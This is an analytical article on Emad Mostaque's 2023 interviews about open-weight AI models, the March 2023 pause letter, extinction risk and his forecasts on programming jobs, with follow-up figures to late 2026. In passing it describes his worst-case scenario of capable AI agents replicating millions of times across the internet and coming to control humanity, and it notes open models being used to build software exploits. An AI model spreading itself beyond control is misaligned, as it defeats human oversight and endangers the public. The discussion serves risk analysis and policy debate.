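# Emad Mostaque's 2023 interviews on open AI models, jobs and AI risk

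## Who was Emad Mostaque in 2023, and why did he argue for open models?

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager who ran Stability AI, a London start-up, until March 2024. The company became famous for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, which anyone could download for free from August 2022. In many interviews in 2023, Mostaque argued for releasing AI models openly and predicted that human programming would end within five years. He also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

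Mostaque was born in Jordan in 1983, lived in Dhaka until he was seven, then moved to Britain, and by 23 he was running his own hedge fund, according to Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022). He told the podcast No Priors (2023) that he came to AI after his son was diagnosed with autism, when he had a team use AI to search the medical literature. In 2020 he started a similar project on COVID and asked companies for access to their models, but some refused. He began paying for the computing of volunteer groups such as EleutherAI, which built open language models, and that funding effort grew into Stability AI.

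Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz developed Stable Diffusion at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University under Björn Ommer, whose group wanted an image generator that ran without a supercomputer, as Time Machine's *Revolutionizing AI* recounts. Stability AI supplied the servers for training, according to LMU's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI*. On 17 October 2022, Stability AI (2022) announced $101 million from investors led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. Bloomberg News' *Digital Media Firm Stability AI Raises Funds at $1 Billion Value* attributes the $1 billion valuation to an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

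His main appearances in 2023 were separate events with different hosts:

- 18 January: the technology news site Sifted, in an interview by Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*
- 16 February: No Priors, with the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil
- March: WIRED
- 13 May: the Sunday Times
- 14 May: the BBC's Sunday programme with Laura Kuenssberg, covered in LBC's *Humans could be controlled by robots, AI firm’s founder warns* (2023)
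- June and November: the podcast Moonshots
- July: CNBC
- Some time in 2023: a symposium in London, the subject of Goldman Sachs' *Stability AI CEO says AI will prove more disruptive than the pandemic*

### What the weights allow

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through an app or a paid interface, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Mostaque usually said "open source", a looser term. Stable Diffusion's licence let companies build closed products on it, and the makers of the portrait app Lensa did so very profitably.

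Training a model takes far more computing than using it, and much of his case rests on that difference. Guo put the core training run of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours on the A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The run produced a file of about two gigabytes. Mostaque described the training as a calculation done once, in advance, on a supercomputer, so that everybody else needs very little computing to make a picture. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion could soon generate images much faster* reproduced his December 2022 post saying that the model took eight seconds on a MacBook Air.

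A person with the file can also train it further. Mostaque told No Priors that users made hundreds of variants of Stable Diffusion within months, and that some combinations of these could draw faces and fingers properly. A company can train the model on its own records without sending them to an outside supplier.

Mostaque put a number on one benefit of open models, which was speed. A diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up over dozens of passes, which is slow. Anyone with the weights can look for a way to get the same picture in fewer passes. He said that one image took 5.6 seconds on an A100 on launch day, and that improvements then on the way would bring this to 25 images a second, a gain of more than 100 times. The arithmetic is right (5.6 × 25 = 140), but most of the gain had not yet been achieved. The transcript gives his figure for February 2023 as "not quite nine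 seconds", which would be slower than at launch. He probably said 0.9, which would mean that the model was already about six times faster and still had to become about 22 times faster to reach 25 images a second.

Roughly that gain did arrive. Stability AI's SDXL Turbo made an image in a single pass, though Mostaque conceded in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Stability AI turbocharges text to image generation with SDXL Turbo* that this meant "less diversity". In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*, an interview from early 2024, he put its speed at 100 images a second. Researchers at MIT and Adobe reported 20 a second with their own one-step method, according to TechSpot. His explanation was a little less accurate than his number, because he had credited the gains to "just getting it out there", while SDXL Turbo came from Stability's own researchers.

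### The argument for release

Mostaque's first argument for open models was about access. In January 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine, as it did in China, Russia, Afghanistan, Belarus, Venezuela and Iran. Mostaque told Smith that this was "fundamentally wrong" because, if OpenAI were the only supplier of image models, an entire country under attack would have no such tools. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to offer the products there consistently with the company's mission, and that it was working to add locations. The spokesperson did not dispute the block or explain why it should include Ukraine. Mostaque's argument is strongest if there is only one supplier or if all suppliers block the same countries, since otherwise a country blocked by one can turn to another. People who already have a model on their own machines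 can keep using it whichever countries suppliers block.

On No Priors, Mostaque argued that a private owner will sell mostly to other businesses, and asked who would build for smaller markets: "who's building the Japan model, or the India model?" He thought states should pay for base models as they pay for other infrastructure. He put AI on the level of 5G, which he said had absorbed trillions of dollars, compared with $100 billion for self-driving cars. Each country would have a model trained on its own material; the examples he gave Mercury were academic papers and national broadcasts. He also thought that several such models combined would beat one large multilingual model, but he offered no evidence for this.

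Mostaque's commercial argument for open models concerned data that companies must keep on their own premises. He said there is far more valuable private data than public data, and he thought it very unlikely that OpenAI or Google would ever install the weights of GPT-3 or PaLM on a customer's premises. Customers can install an open model themselves. This seems to me the soundest part of his argument, if only because it does not require the open model to be the best one. He acknowledged that a model trained on a firm's own data "may not be as good but maybe better for you".

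Mostaque told the BBC that people should not have to rely on trust. Fortune China (2023) reported him saying that a developer who builds in the open should expect criticism for what it gets wrong and would hope for praise for what it gets right.

Mostaque argued that the base model should be public infrastructure and that private firms should compete on the stages that follow. In his account, a huge initial training run produces the base model. Developers then teach it to follow instructions with the help of human annotators, fine-tune it on specialist material, and put it to work with a person checking the results. He used the example of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). He said PaLM scored about 50% on medical answers, its instruction-tuned version 70%, and a version fed with medical information 92%. The example shows that the later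 stages add a lot, but not that the base needs to be open, because Google carried out all the stages in-house on a model it never released.

Mostaque expected the big companies to keep their models closed for four or five years, until one of them gave away its costly models to make its rivals' product worthless, much as Google gave away Gmail to support its main business. Stability AI was meant to bring that moment forward. His one limit on openness was that governments should register models above a certain size.

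### The objections

Critics most often complained that people used Stable Diffusion for pornography and deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Smith records Mostaque's earlier answer to the news site TechCrunch: "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". On the podcast Mostaque added that the "bad guys" already had such models and thousands of A100s to run them on. That may be true of states, but people can misuse the model without a cluster of A100s. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described such cases to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. In a couple of months, his team had seen at least five instances of people using what appeared to be offshoots of Stable Diffusion to digitally undress schoolchildren or make explicit images of them. Some of the makers were pupils at the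 same school.

Stability AI did try to build in protection. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it filtered explicit images out of the training data, chiefly, Mostaque said, to stop people from using the model to make such images of children. Users were furious. Mostaque replied that anyone could train the model further on whatever they liked, and a group called Unstable Diffusion was already raising $25 million to do so with 75 million explicit images, excluding children. The freedom to retrain the model, which he offered to disappointed users, also let them undo the safeguard. The measures he later listed for OpenUK have a similar weakness. The effect of filtering the training data remains in the downloaded model, at least until somebody retrains it. Filters on prompts and outputs work where the company runs the model, but a user running it at home can leave them out.

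A developer also can't recall a model it has released. The version that caused the most trouble was Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, which Stability AI says it did not release. Runway, which had helped develop the original model, put out its own version that October. A year later, 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to Stanford research reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). The model was by then on many people's own computers, so "we can't take that back", said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

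That research was *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December 2023. Thiel wanted to know how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was in LAION-5B, a public dataset that a German-founded non-profit had compiled with funding from Stability AI. Parts of the dataset had been used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion web links to images, not the images themselves, with captions and a few automatic scores, one of which estimates how likely an image is to be explicit.

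Thiel's team never viewed the images. They took the links with the highest scores for explicit content and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse material. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre, whose staff are allowed to view such images, to confirm. The team then searched the dataset for entries mathematically close to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn flagged likely abuse material that was not yet in any database. Finally, the team compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

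The team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The suspected instances amount to about one link in 1.8 million. This is an undercount, because some 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times higher. The images' effect on the model's behaviour is uncertain. The study says only that they probably had some influence beyond the model's ability to combine what it had learned about sexual activity with what it had learned about children, and that repeated copies were a particular problem because they reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

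LAION took the dataset down immediately and later released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*. Thiel knew of no comparable removal of the models trained on the original dataset.

This episode can support arguments both for and against open models. Thiel could do the audit only because the dataset was public, which matches what Mostaque had said about scrutiny replacing trust, and Thiel told Hendrix that he expected closed models to have the same problem to varying degrees. But the audit did not depend on open weights, which made its findings hard to act on. A company with a closed model can block prompts and discard outputs after the fact. Thiel preferred public audits of everyone's training data, and he regretted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become both safer and less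 transparent.

The risks of open models now extend beyond images. In October 2026, researchers at the institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this result. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) repeats the old point that guardrails can be removed, this time about cyber and biological capabilities.

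### The two forecasts in late 2026

On No Priors, Mostaque predicted that base models "will all be open source". He based this partly on a claim that Stability AI could draw on more computing power than Microsoft or Google. He gave no date, although Gil had asked about the next five to ten years.

So far this has not happened. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, including their base models. One big American company, Meta, did begin releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, well before the four or five years he had allowed, but it later went back to closed models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an interface.

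A second tier of open models exists close behind the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 as the time since a closed model first matched the best open model's score on an index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed Claude model had reached 93 days before that date. The leading closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model is released (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out), so a single reading should not be given too much weight. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

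The gap is wider on other tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The most likely reason is that developers, knowingly or not, train towards tests they can see. If so, the headline figures somewhat understate the gap. Overall, open models are roughly three to six months behind on general measures, and further behind on unfamiliar or specialised tasks.

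Mostaque pictured governments and academics making open models, with Stability AI as coordinator. Instead, the leading open models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though Alibaba keeps some of its larger models closed. OpenAI and Google have also released open models but keep their best models closed.

His other forecast was that within five years, by February 2028, "small models will outperform large models massively" and models at the level of ChatGPT would run on smartphones. He had some evidence for this. OpenAI had reported that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained to follow instructions, outperformed the original 175-billion-parameter model, and a three-billion-parameter Google model beat GPT-3 on some tasks. But both comparisons were between a well-tuned small model and a large one that had not been tuned in the same way.

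The large models pulled ahead again once they received it too. OpenAI sells several sizes of the same generation, which allows a fairly clean test. The scores below are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 145.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | 146.2 |
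| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 148.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.1 |

On present evidence, Mostaque's forecast that small models would outperform large ones is wrong for models of the same date, because the larger model scores higher within each generation. Small models do outperform older large ones, and the smallest far outscores the flagship of 2023. Mostaque also had in mind a "hive" of many models working together, which scores for single models do not test.

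The part about smartphones looks more likely to come true. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, and the ChatGPT he was talking about is now just over four years old. A graphics card is much more powerful than a phone, but there is more than a year left.

The best open models have become enormous. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, about 700 times the size of Stable Diffusion. Anyone may download it, but few people could run it at home, so most people who want to use the best open model must again rent it from a company with a data centre.

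## Why did he sign the pause letter, and what risks did he see?

Mostaque wanted everyone to have AI models, but in March 2023 he also signed a letter asking companies to pause training more powerful ones. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute gathered signatures privately before the letter became news on 29 March. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The institute wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) pointed out that the letter offered no way to verify a pause.

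The pause would have let most AI work continue. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of products already on the market, and that only a "very small pool of actors" could train the systems it had in mind. It suggested measuring a model's power by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A pause could then apply to training runs above some threshold, but the institute gave no figure.

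The letter also contained a list of longer-term measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to track leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

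### His reasons for signing

Mostaque told WIRED, "Those making these have themselves said they could be an existential threat". He said they had no plan to remove the risk entirely, so it was time to put commercial priorities aside and assess the technology. He relied on what other developers had admitted and did not describe any specific way things might go wrong.

Mostaque's later accounts are more personal. In April 2026 he told Shapira, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, that he had needed a break because "it's too much" and, more importantly, that there had been no discussion of the risks. He also said he thought he was the only AI chief executive to sign apart from Elon Musk, who started his own AI company afterwards. He was wrong, as Kahn (2023) also listed Connor Leahy among the signatories. Leahy ran Conjecture, a London company that grew out of EleutherAI,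 one of the volunteer groups Mostaque had funded. The biggest developers did stay away. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google.

A signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of what the signer believed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, reports why early signatories signed. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to attract the attention of regulators or the public. Peter Reiner of the University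 of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it. But signatories outside the study gave similarly varied reasons. Peter Stone of the University of Texas told WIRED that he was not personally worried about existential dangers and wanted people to get some experience with GPT-4 before anyone built its successor. Musk said in June that he never expected anyone to agree to the pause and wanted to state his view "for the record", according to Fortune (2023).

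Struckman and Kupiec do not name Mostaque among their interviewees. In his statement to WIRED, he was closer to the letter's argument than most of them were, because he cited the existential threat and asked for the pause itself. His statements from before the letter help show how seriously he meant it.

### What he had proposed in February

Six weeks earlier, Mostaque had told No Priors that AI needed regulation because "we are dealing with an unknown, unknown". He wanted developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, as they might register other technologies with both civilian and military uses. He mentioned biological weapons as a comparison. He also wanted a dedicated international team to work out how to test such models, and labs to share what they knew about safety.

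He also worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as people across most tasks). Each developer has a reason to hurry, even if all of them fear the result, because building AGI first is one way to stop a rival from building it. Mostaque thought governments had not yet made AGI their top priority. Once they did, he expected tens or hundreds of billions to go into bigger models, so he preferred immediate international action. He admitted he was too overworked to lead it.

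Mostaque proposed replacing one giant model with "millions of models that reflect the diversity of humanity", combined into a larger system. He thought this was more likely to produce an AGI aligned with human wishes than trying to make a "massive elder god of weirdness" obey. One of the hosts replied that we would get a hive of elder gods instead.

The joke was a fair objection. Mostaque said that small models were less dangerous but that combining them might not be safe, and that nobody knew yet. His preferred route to AGI therefore depended on a step whose safety he doubted. Registration would not have helped much either, because a rule that applies to each training run would not cover a system made of a thousand models that were each below the threshold.

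He also wanted labels on AI-generated advertising, because he expected Google and Meta to use persuasive models to manipulate people. He wanted an international agreement on autonomous weapons. But he opposed holding a model's creators responsible for whatever people produced with it, a rule he attributed to the European Union. That rule would have been particularly hard on a company whose models anyone could download and alter.

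### The BBC interview and the extinction statement

In May 2023 Mostaque told the BBC that, in the worst case, AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity" (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario*). He imagined agents more capable than people spreading across the internet, with perhaps a million copies replicating, and asked what democracy would mean then.

He did not expect this to happen. He guessed that AI would behave as it does in the film *Her*, in which the machines outgrow their human companions and leave. People would seem "a bit boring" to them. He supported this only by analogy, arguing that although nobody can imagine something more capable than all of us, everybody knows people more capable than themselves. The analogy is weak, because a more capable person still has human needs and lives under human laws. Mostaque conceded that he could be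 wrong and said the public should discuss it.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Shapira said to Mostaque on air in 2026 that Mostaque had signed it and called it the "minimum viable existential risk statement", Mostaque did not dispute this. The statement committed him to much less than the March letter had. The Center later explained that the statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, while the March letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

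### Could he support both a pause and open release?

A person can consistently favour sharing today's models while wanting to delay much larger ones. Whether Mostaque was giving anything up depends on how large Stability AI's models were. The 150,000 A100 hours that went into Stable Diffusion allow a rough calculation. The chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the run achieved about 40% of that, its training compute was:

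150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²² operations

The European Union's later AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Stable Diffusion was trained with about 1/150 of that amount. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around twice the threshold.

Language models need more computing power than image models, and Stability AI was training some with up to 100 billion parameters. Mostaque said he did not think anyone needed more parameters than that. He planned to follow the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, under which developers train on roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 100-billion-parameter model would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.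 That is still about an eighth of the European threshold. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected any model that Stability AI was known to have released or to be training.

Critics could argue that Mostaque signed out of self-interest, since his company could have kept working while its strongest competitors paused. Mollman noted that Stability AI was "racing ahead" with new products, including a text-to-animation tool released that week, and was looking for investors.

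A six-month pause would not have helped Mostaque's company much, which is the best reply to the suspicion that he signed so it could catch up. The institute argued that six months was too short for that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought that at most four organisations could train a system above GPT-4 within six months anyway. Those organisations could have used the pause to collect data and improve their methods, and then trained a better model than they would have otherwise. Mostaque had also asked for regulation of very large models before the letter appeared, while claiming access to more computing power than Microsoft or Google. If that claim was true, the rule he proposed would have constrained his own company too. The models it was actually training suggest that he gave up little by signing, but he may still have been sincere.

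The letter's passage on leaked models is harder to reconcile with Mostaque's business. A leak matters because the developer loses control of the weights, and Stability AI gave up that control on purpose. Mowshowitz thought training was the most promising stage at which to limit AI. He had little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for a model like Meta's Llama, whose weights were already in circulation. Mostaque's worst case was AI replicating across the internet, which is also easier when the weights are free to copy.

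He did support the letter's other aim in that passage, to help people recognise synthetic material. He told No Priors that Stability AI had considered a $200,000 prize for a deepfake detector. The company dropped the plan after someone pointed out that developers could use a good detector to train a better generator. He thought labels attached to files were more promising and said the company was working on them with Adobe. But users can leave off a label as easily as a filter, so labels work better for proving that material is genuine than for catching fakes.

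Other signatories felt the same conflict. Phillip Isola, an MIT researcher and a lifelong supporter of open source, told Struckman and Kupiec that he found it "deeply uncomfortable" to think about whether developers should open-source these systems.

Mostaque's position made sense in 2023 if size was a good guide to danger and open models stayed small. Neither condition holds now, because open models have grown enormous and small ones outperform the large ones of 2023. Mostaque proposed registering models by compute in the same interview where he made his forecast about small models, and he apparently did not notice that the forecast would undermine the proposal.

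In a 2026 episode of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said that today's leading models were below the "pause level" of 10²⁷ operations that people had discussed years ago, and that developers no longer needed more computing to make something dangerous. The 2023 letter contained no such number. He concluded that regulation could not keep up and that people should concentrate on defence.

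On the same podcast, the host, Brian Keating, asked him to choose between two buttons. One would permanently pause the training of all frontier models, the most advanced ones, and the other would release all their weights to the public. Mostaque said he would "definitely" choose the pause. He expected open models to catch up anyway, because people would keep optimising them.

His opponent was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence. Yampolskiy asked how giving "every psychopath" access to the most advanced AI could improve safety. Mostaque said he would agree, "but on the flip side, it's coming anyway". As an example of open models helping defenders, he said the AI company Hugging Face had used the Chinese open model GLM to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because the leading closed models restrict work on cybersecurity.

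This is a considerable retreat from the case for openness he made in 2023. He now concedes that sharing the most powerful systems makes the world less safe, and justifies open models mainly by arguing that nobody can stop their spread and that defenders need them too. The first argument is weaker coming from a developer, because each release helps make the spread inevitable.

### What followed the letter

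The labs did not pause. OpenAI told WIRED at the time that it was not training GPT-5, contrary to what the letter implied, but it made no promise about the following months. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, who had not expected the labs to stop, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The letter got people talking, as many of its signatories had wanted, but it is less clear whether that helped. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter in 2023 without signing it, but in October 2025 he wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had been wrong to welcome it. In 2026, however, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on being able to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

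Mostaque is now pessimistic about a pause. When Shapira asked about an international treaty that would let governments stop AI development, Mostaque said it would be valuable but was "probably too late", because countries already saw AI as a race. In February 2023, he had wanted countries to act before they saw it that way.

In The Tea with Myriam François' *The Last Economy* (2025), he gave a 50% chance that AI would wipe out humanity over the next 10 to 20 years. His statement to WIRED included no such estimate. He repeated the 50% figure to Shapira, to Keating and, in July 2026, in *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* (2026), where he called it "a coin toss". He told Shapira that he had reached this estimate a couple of years before, and that it was part of the reason he left Stability AI.

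Mostaque thought the risk arose because developers train models on general knowledge without giving them values, and then put them in charge of important systems. He thought the result would be either extinction or abundance, with little in between. His most frequent example was one bad software update in a world with a billion robots. He found it hard to see the risk falling below 30 or 40%, even if everyone adopted his plan to give citizens and governments open AI systems that work for them.

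Mostaque has not shown how he gets from his scenarios to 50%, and having two possible outcomes does not make them equally likely. He told Keating that there was no real way to quantify the risk and that people should treat such numbers as a conversation starter. He often adds that most experts he knows say 10 to 20%, which he compares to Russian roulette. That comparison is accurate, since one bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%. His argument for taking the risk seriously would work just as well with the experts' number.

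## What did he predict about jobs, and what has happened since?

Mostaque's best-known forecast was "There's no programmers in five years". He made it in March 2023, but several news sites reported it in July as if he had just said it.

### When he said it

Goldman Sachs published the line in an undated account of its London symposium. *AI will replace programmers in 5 years* (Agarwal, 2023) summarised that account on 1 April, so Mostaque must have spoken by then.

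He said the same to Peter Diamandis, who hosts the podcast Moonshots and runs a yearly summit for entrepreneurs and investors. The episode, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Why AI Matters w/ Emad Mostaque* (2023), appeared on 29 June, but it is almost certainly a recording of Mostaque's talk at the summit on 20 March. A summary of the episode, *Why AI Matters And How To Deal With The Coming Change* (2023), notes that Diamandis recorded it at the summit, and its length of 32 minutes fits the half-hour Mostaque was given in the summit programme (Abundance360, 2023). The forecast was therefore fifteen weeks old when Business Today's *Stability AI CEO says AI will replace human programmers in future* (2023) reported it on 5 July, and its five years end in March 2028.

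By July his prediction was milder. Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* reports that he later said he had meant traditional coders. He told analysts at the bank UBS that AI would work as a "co-pilot" and that "classical programming" would need fewer people. In a second Moonshots episode, summarised in *The Most Likely Outcomes of an AI Future with Emad Mostaque* (2023), he said that no coder would work without AI, and that lawyers, accountants and engineers would all be "AI-assisted" within ten years. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the headlines, because people would still work as programmers.

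### His reasons

Mostaque told the Goldman Sachs audience that ChatGPT could pass Google's exam for a high-level software engineer, although nobody had built it specifically for programming. DailyAI reported that he called it the "Glue Level 3" exam, presumably mishearing "Google". CNBC had reported early in 2023 that Google staff tried ChatGPT on the company's interview questions and found that it would be hired at level 3. Level 3 is Google's entry grade for engineers, so Mostaque was wrong to call it high-level. Interview questions are also short and self-contained, whereas much of a programmer's job is working out what a large existing program does and what to change in it.

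Mostaque addressed part of that problem when he compared AI to "a really talented intern with a bad memory". A chatbot in early 2023 could take in only a few thousand words at a time, far less than a large program contains. He thought that once developers fixed this, the intern might be ready for promotion to analyst or associate. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, also compared AI to an intern in a later interview with Platformer. He still had to direct his "genius intern" because it was sloppy and had bad ideas, faults that a better memory does not fix.

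### Where the 41% came from

Mostaque also told both audiences that AI had generated 41% of the code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. The Goldman Sachs account has him saying 41% of all new code, while DailyAI quotes him as saying "all code right now".

GitHub does not seem to have published a figure of 41%, but it and its owner, Microsoft, had published several close to it. All of them concerned Copilot, GitHub's assistant that suggests code as a programmer types:

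- GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, put the AI's share at 40% among developers using the tool, as The Decoder reported.
- On 14 February 2023, GitHub (2023) said that Copilot was behind an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% the previous June. In the language Java it was 61%.
- On 7 March, Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told investors that 40% of the code Copilot users were checking in was "AI-generated and unmodified", according to the transcript of Microsoft's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference* (2023).

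BitPinas' *AI to Replace Human Programmers in 5 Years?* suggests that Mostaque had Dohmke's number in mind. Guthrie's is as likely, since he gave it 13 days before the summit. In either case Mostaque took a share of the code written by Copilot users and presented it as a share of all code. The two are related like this:

AI share of all code = AI share of Copilot users' code × Copilot users' share of all code

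Leaving out other AI tools, Copilot users would have had to write 89% of all the code on GitHub for the answer to be 41% when the first term is 46%. GitHub claimed 100 million developers at the start of 2023 and a little over one million Copilot users. If those users wrote as much code as everybody else, the answer is about 0.5%. The real share was probably higher, because many GitHub accounts are dormant and some programmers were pasting in code from ChatGPT, but it can't have been anywhere near 41%. Even in August 2025, Copilot had only 20 million users among 150 million developers, according to TBPN Digest's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke* (2025).

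GitHub's own wording made the mistake easy. In another announcement that February, GitHub (2023) wrote of "46% of code being built using GitHub Copilot across all programming languages", which a hurried reader could take to mean all code everywhere. ITPro's *GitHub* reported a third figure, that programmers accepted about 30% of Copilot's suggestions. This is a share of what the tool offered, and is a poor guide to how much of the finished program came from it.

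Later figures for whole companies were lower than Mostaque's. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20 to 30% of the company's code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code*. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?*, a fact-checking page, relies on an analysis of 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026. That analysis found that AI wrote 26.9% of production code, up from 22% a quarter earlier. At that pace the share would reach 41% around the end of 2026, more than three years after Mostaque announced that figure.

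### Programming work since 2023

"No programmers" can mean that people stop typing code, that the occupation shrinks, or that it disappears. Mostaque encouraged all three readings at different times. At the summit he advised teaching children to ask great questions rather than teaching them the programming language Python, which suggests that people will stop typing code. He talked to UBS about needing fewer people.

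People now type much less code themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

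Rewrites are a favourable case because AI agents can use the old program to see what the new one should do and to check their work, whereas a new product has no such model. Judging by the 26.9% figure, most programmers were also probably still writing most of their code at the start of the year. Even so, this version of the forecast could well be right for many companies by March 2028. Dohmke expected something similar, and said in Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"* that it did not mean replacing the developer.

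Whether the number of developers falls depends on how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper to make. Guthrie told investors that Copilot made developers 55% more productive, and asked whether any company would refuse "55% more developers overnight". At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of work would need only about 65 of every 100 developers, while one with a long backlog could keep all 100 and get through it faster. Guthrie thought most companies had such a backlog, since they could not hire as many engineers as they wanted.

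The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, separately from software developers, who also design the software. According to its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, programmer jobs fell 18% between 2022 and 2024, from about 147,000 to 121,000, while jobs for software developers and testers rose from about 1.8 million to 1.9 million. Total employment across the two groups grew. Programmers come closest to Mostaque's "traditional coders", but the bureau was already forecasting a decline in their jobs before ChatGPT existed. These counts end before AI agents became good enough to do the rewrites of 2026, so they do not measure the agents' effect on employment.

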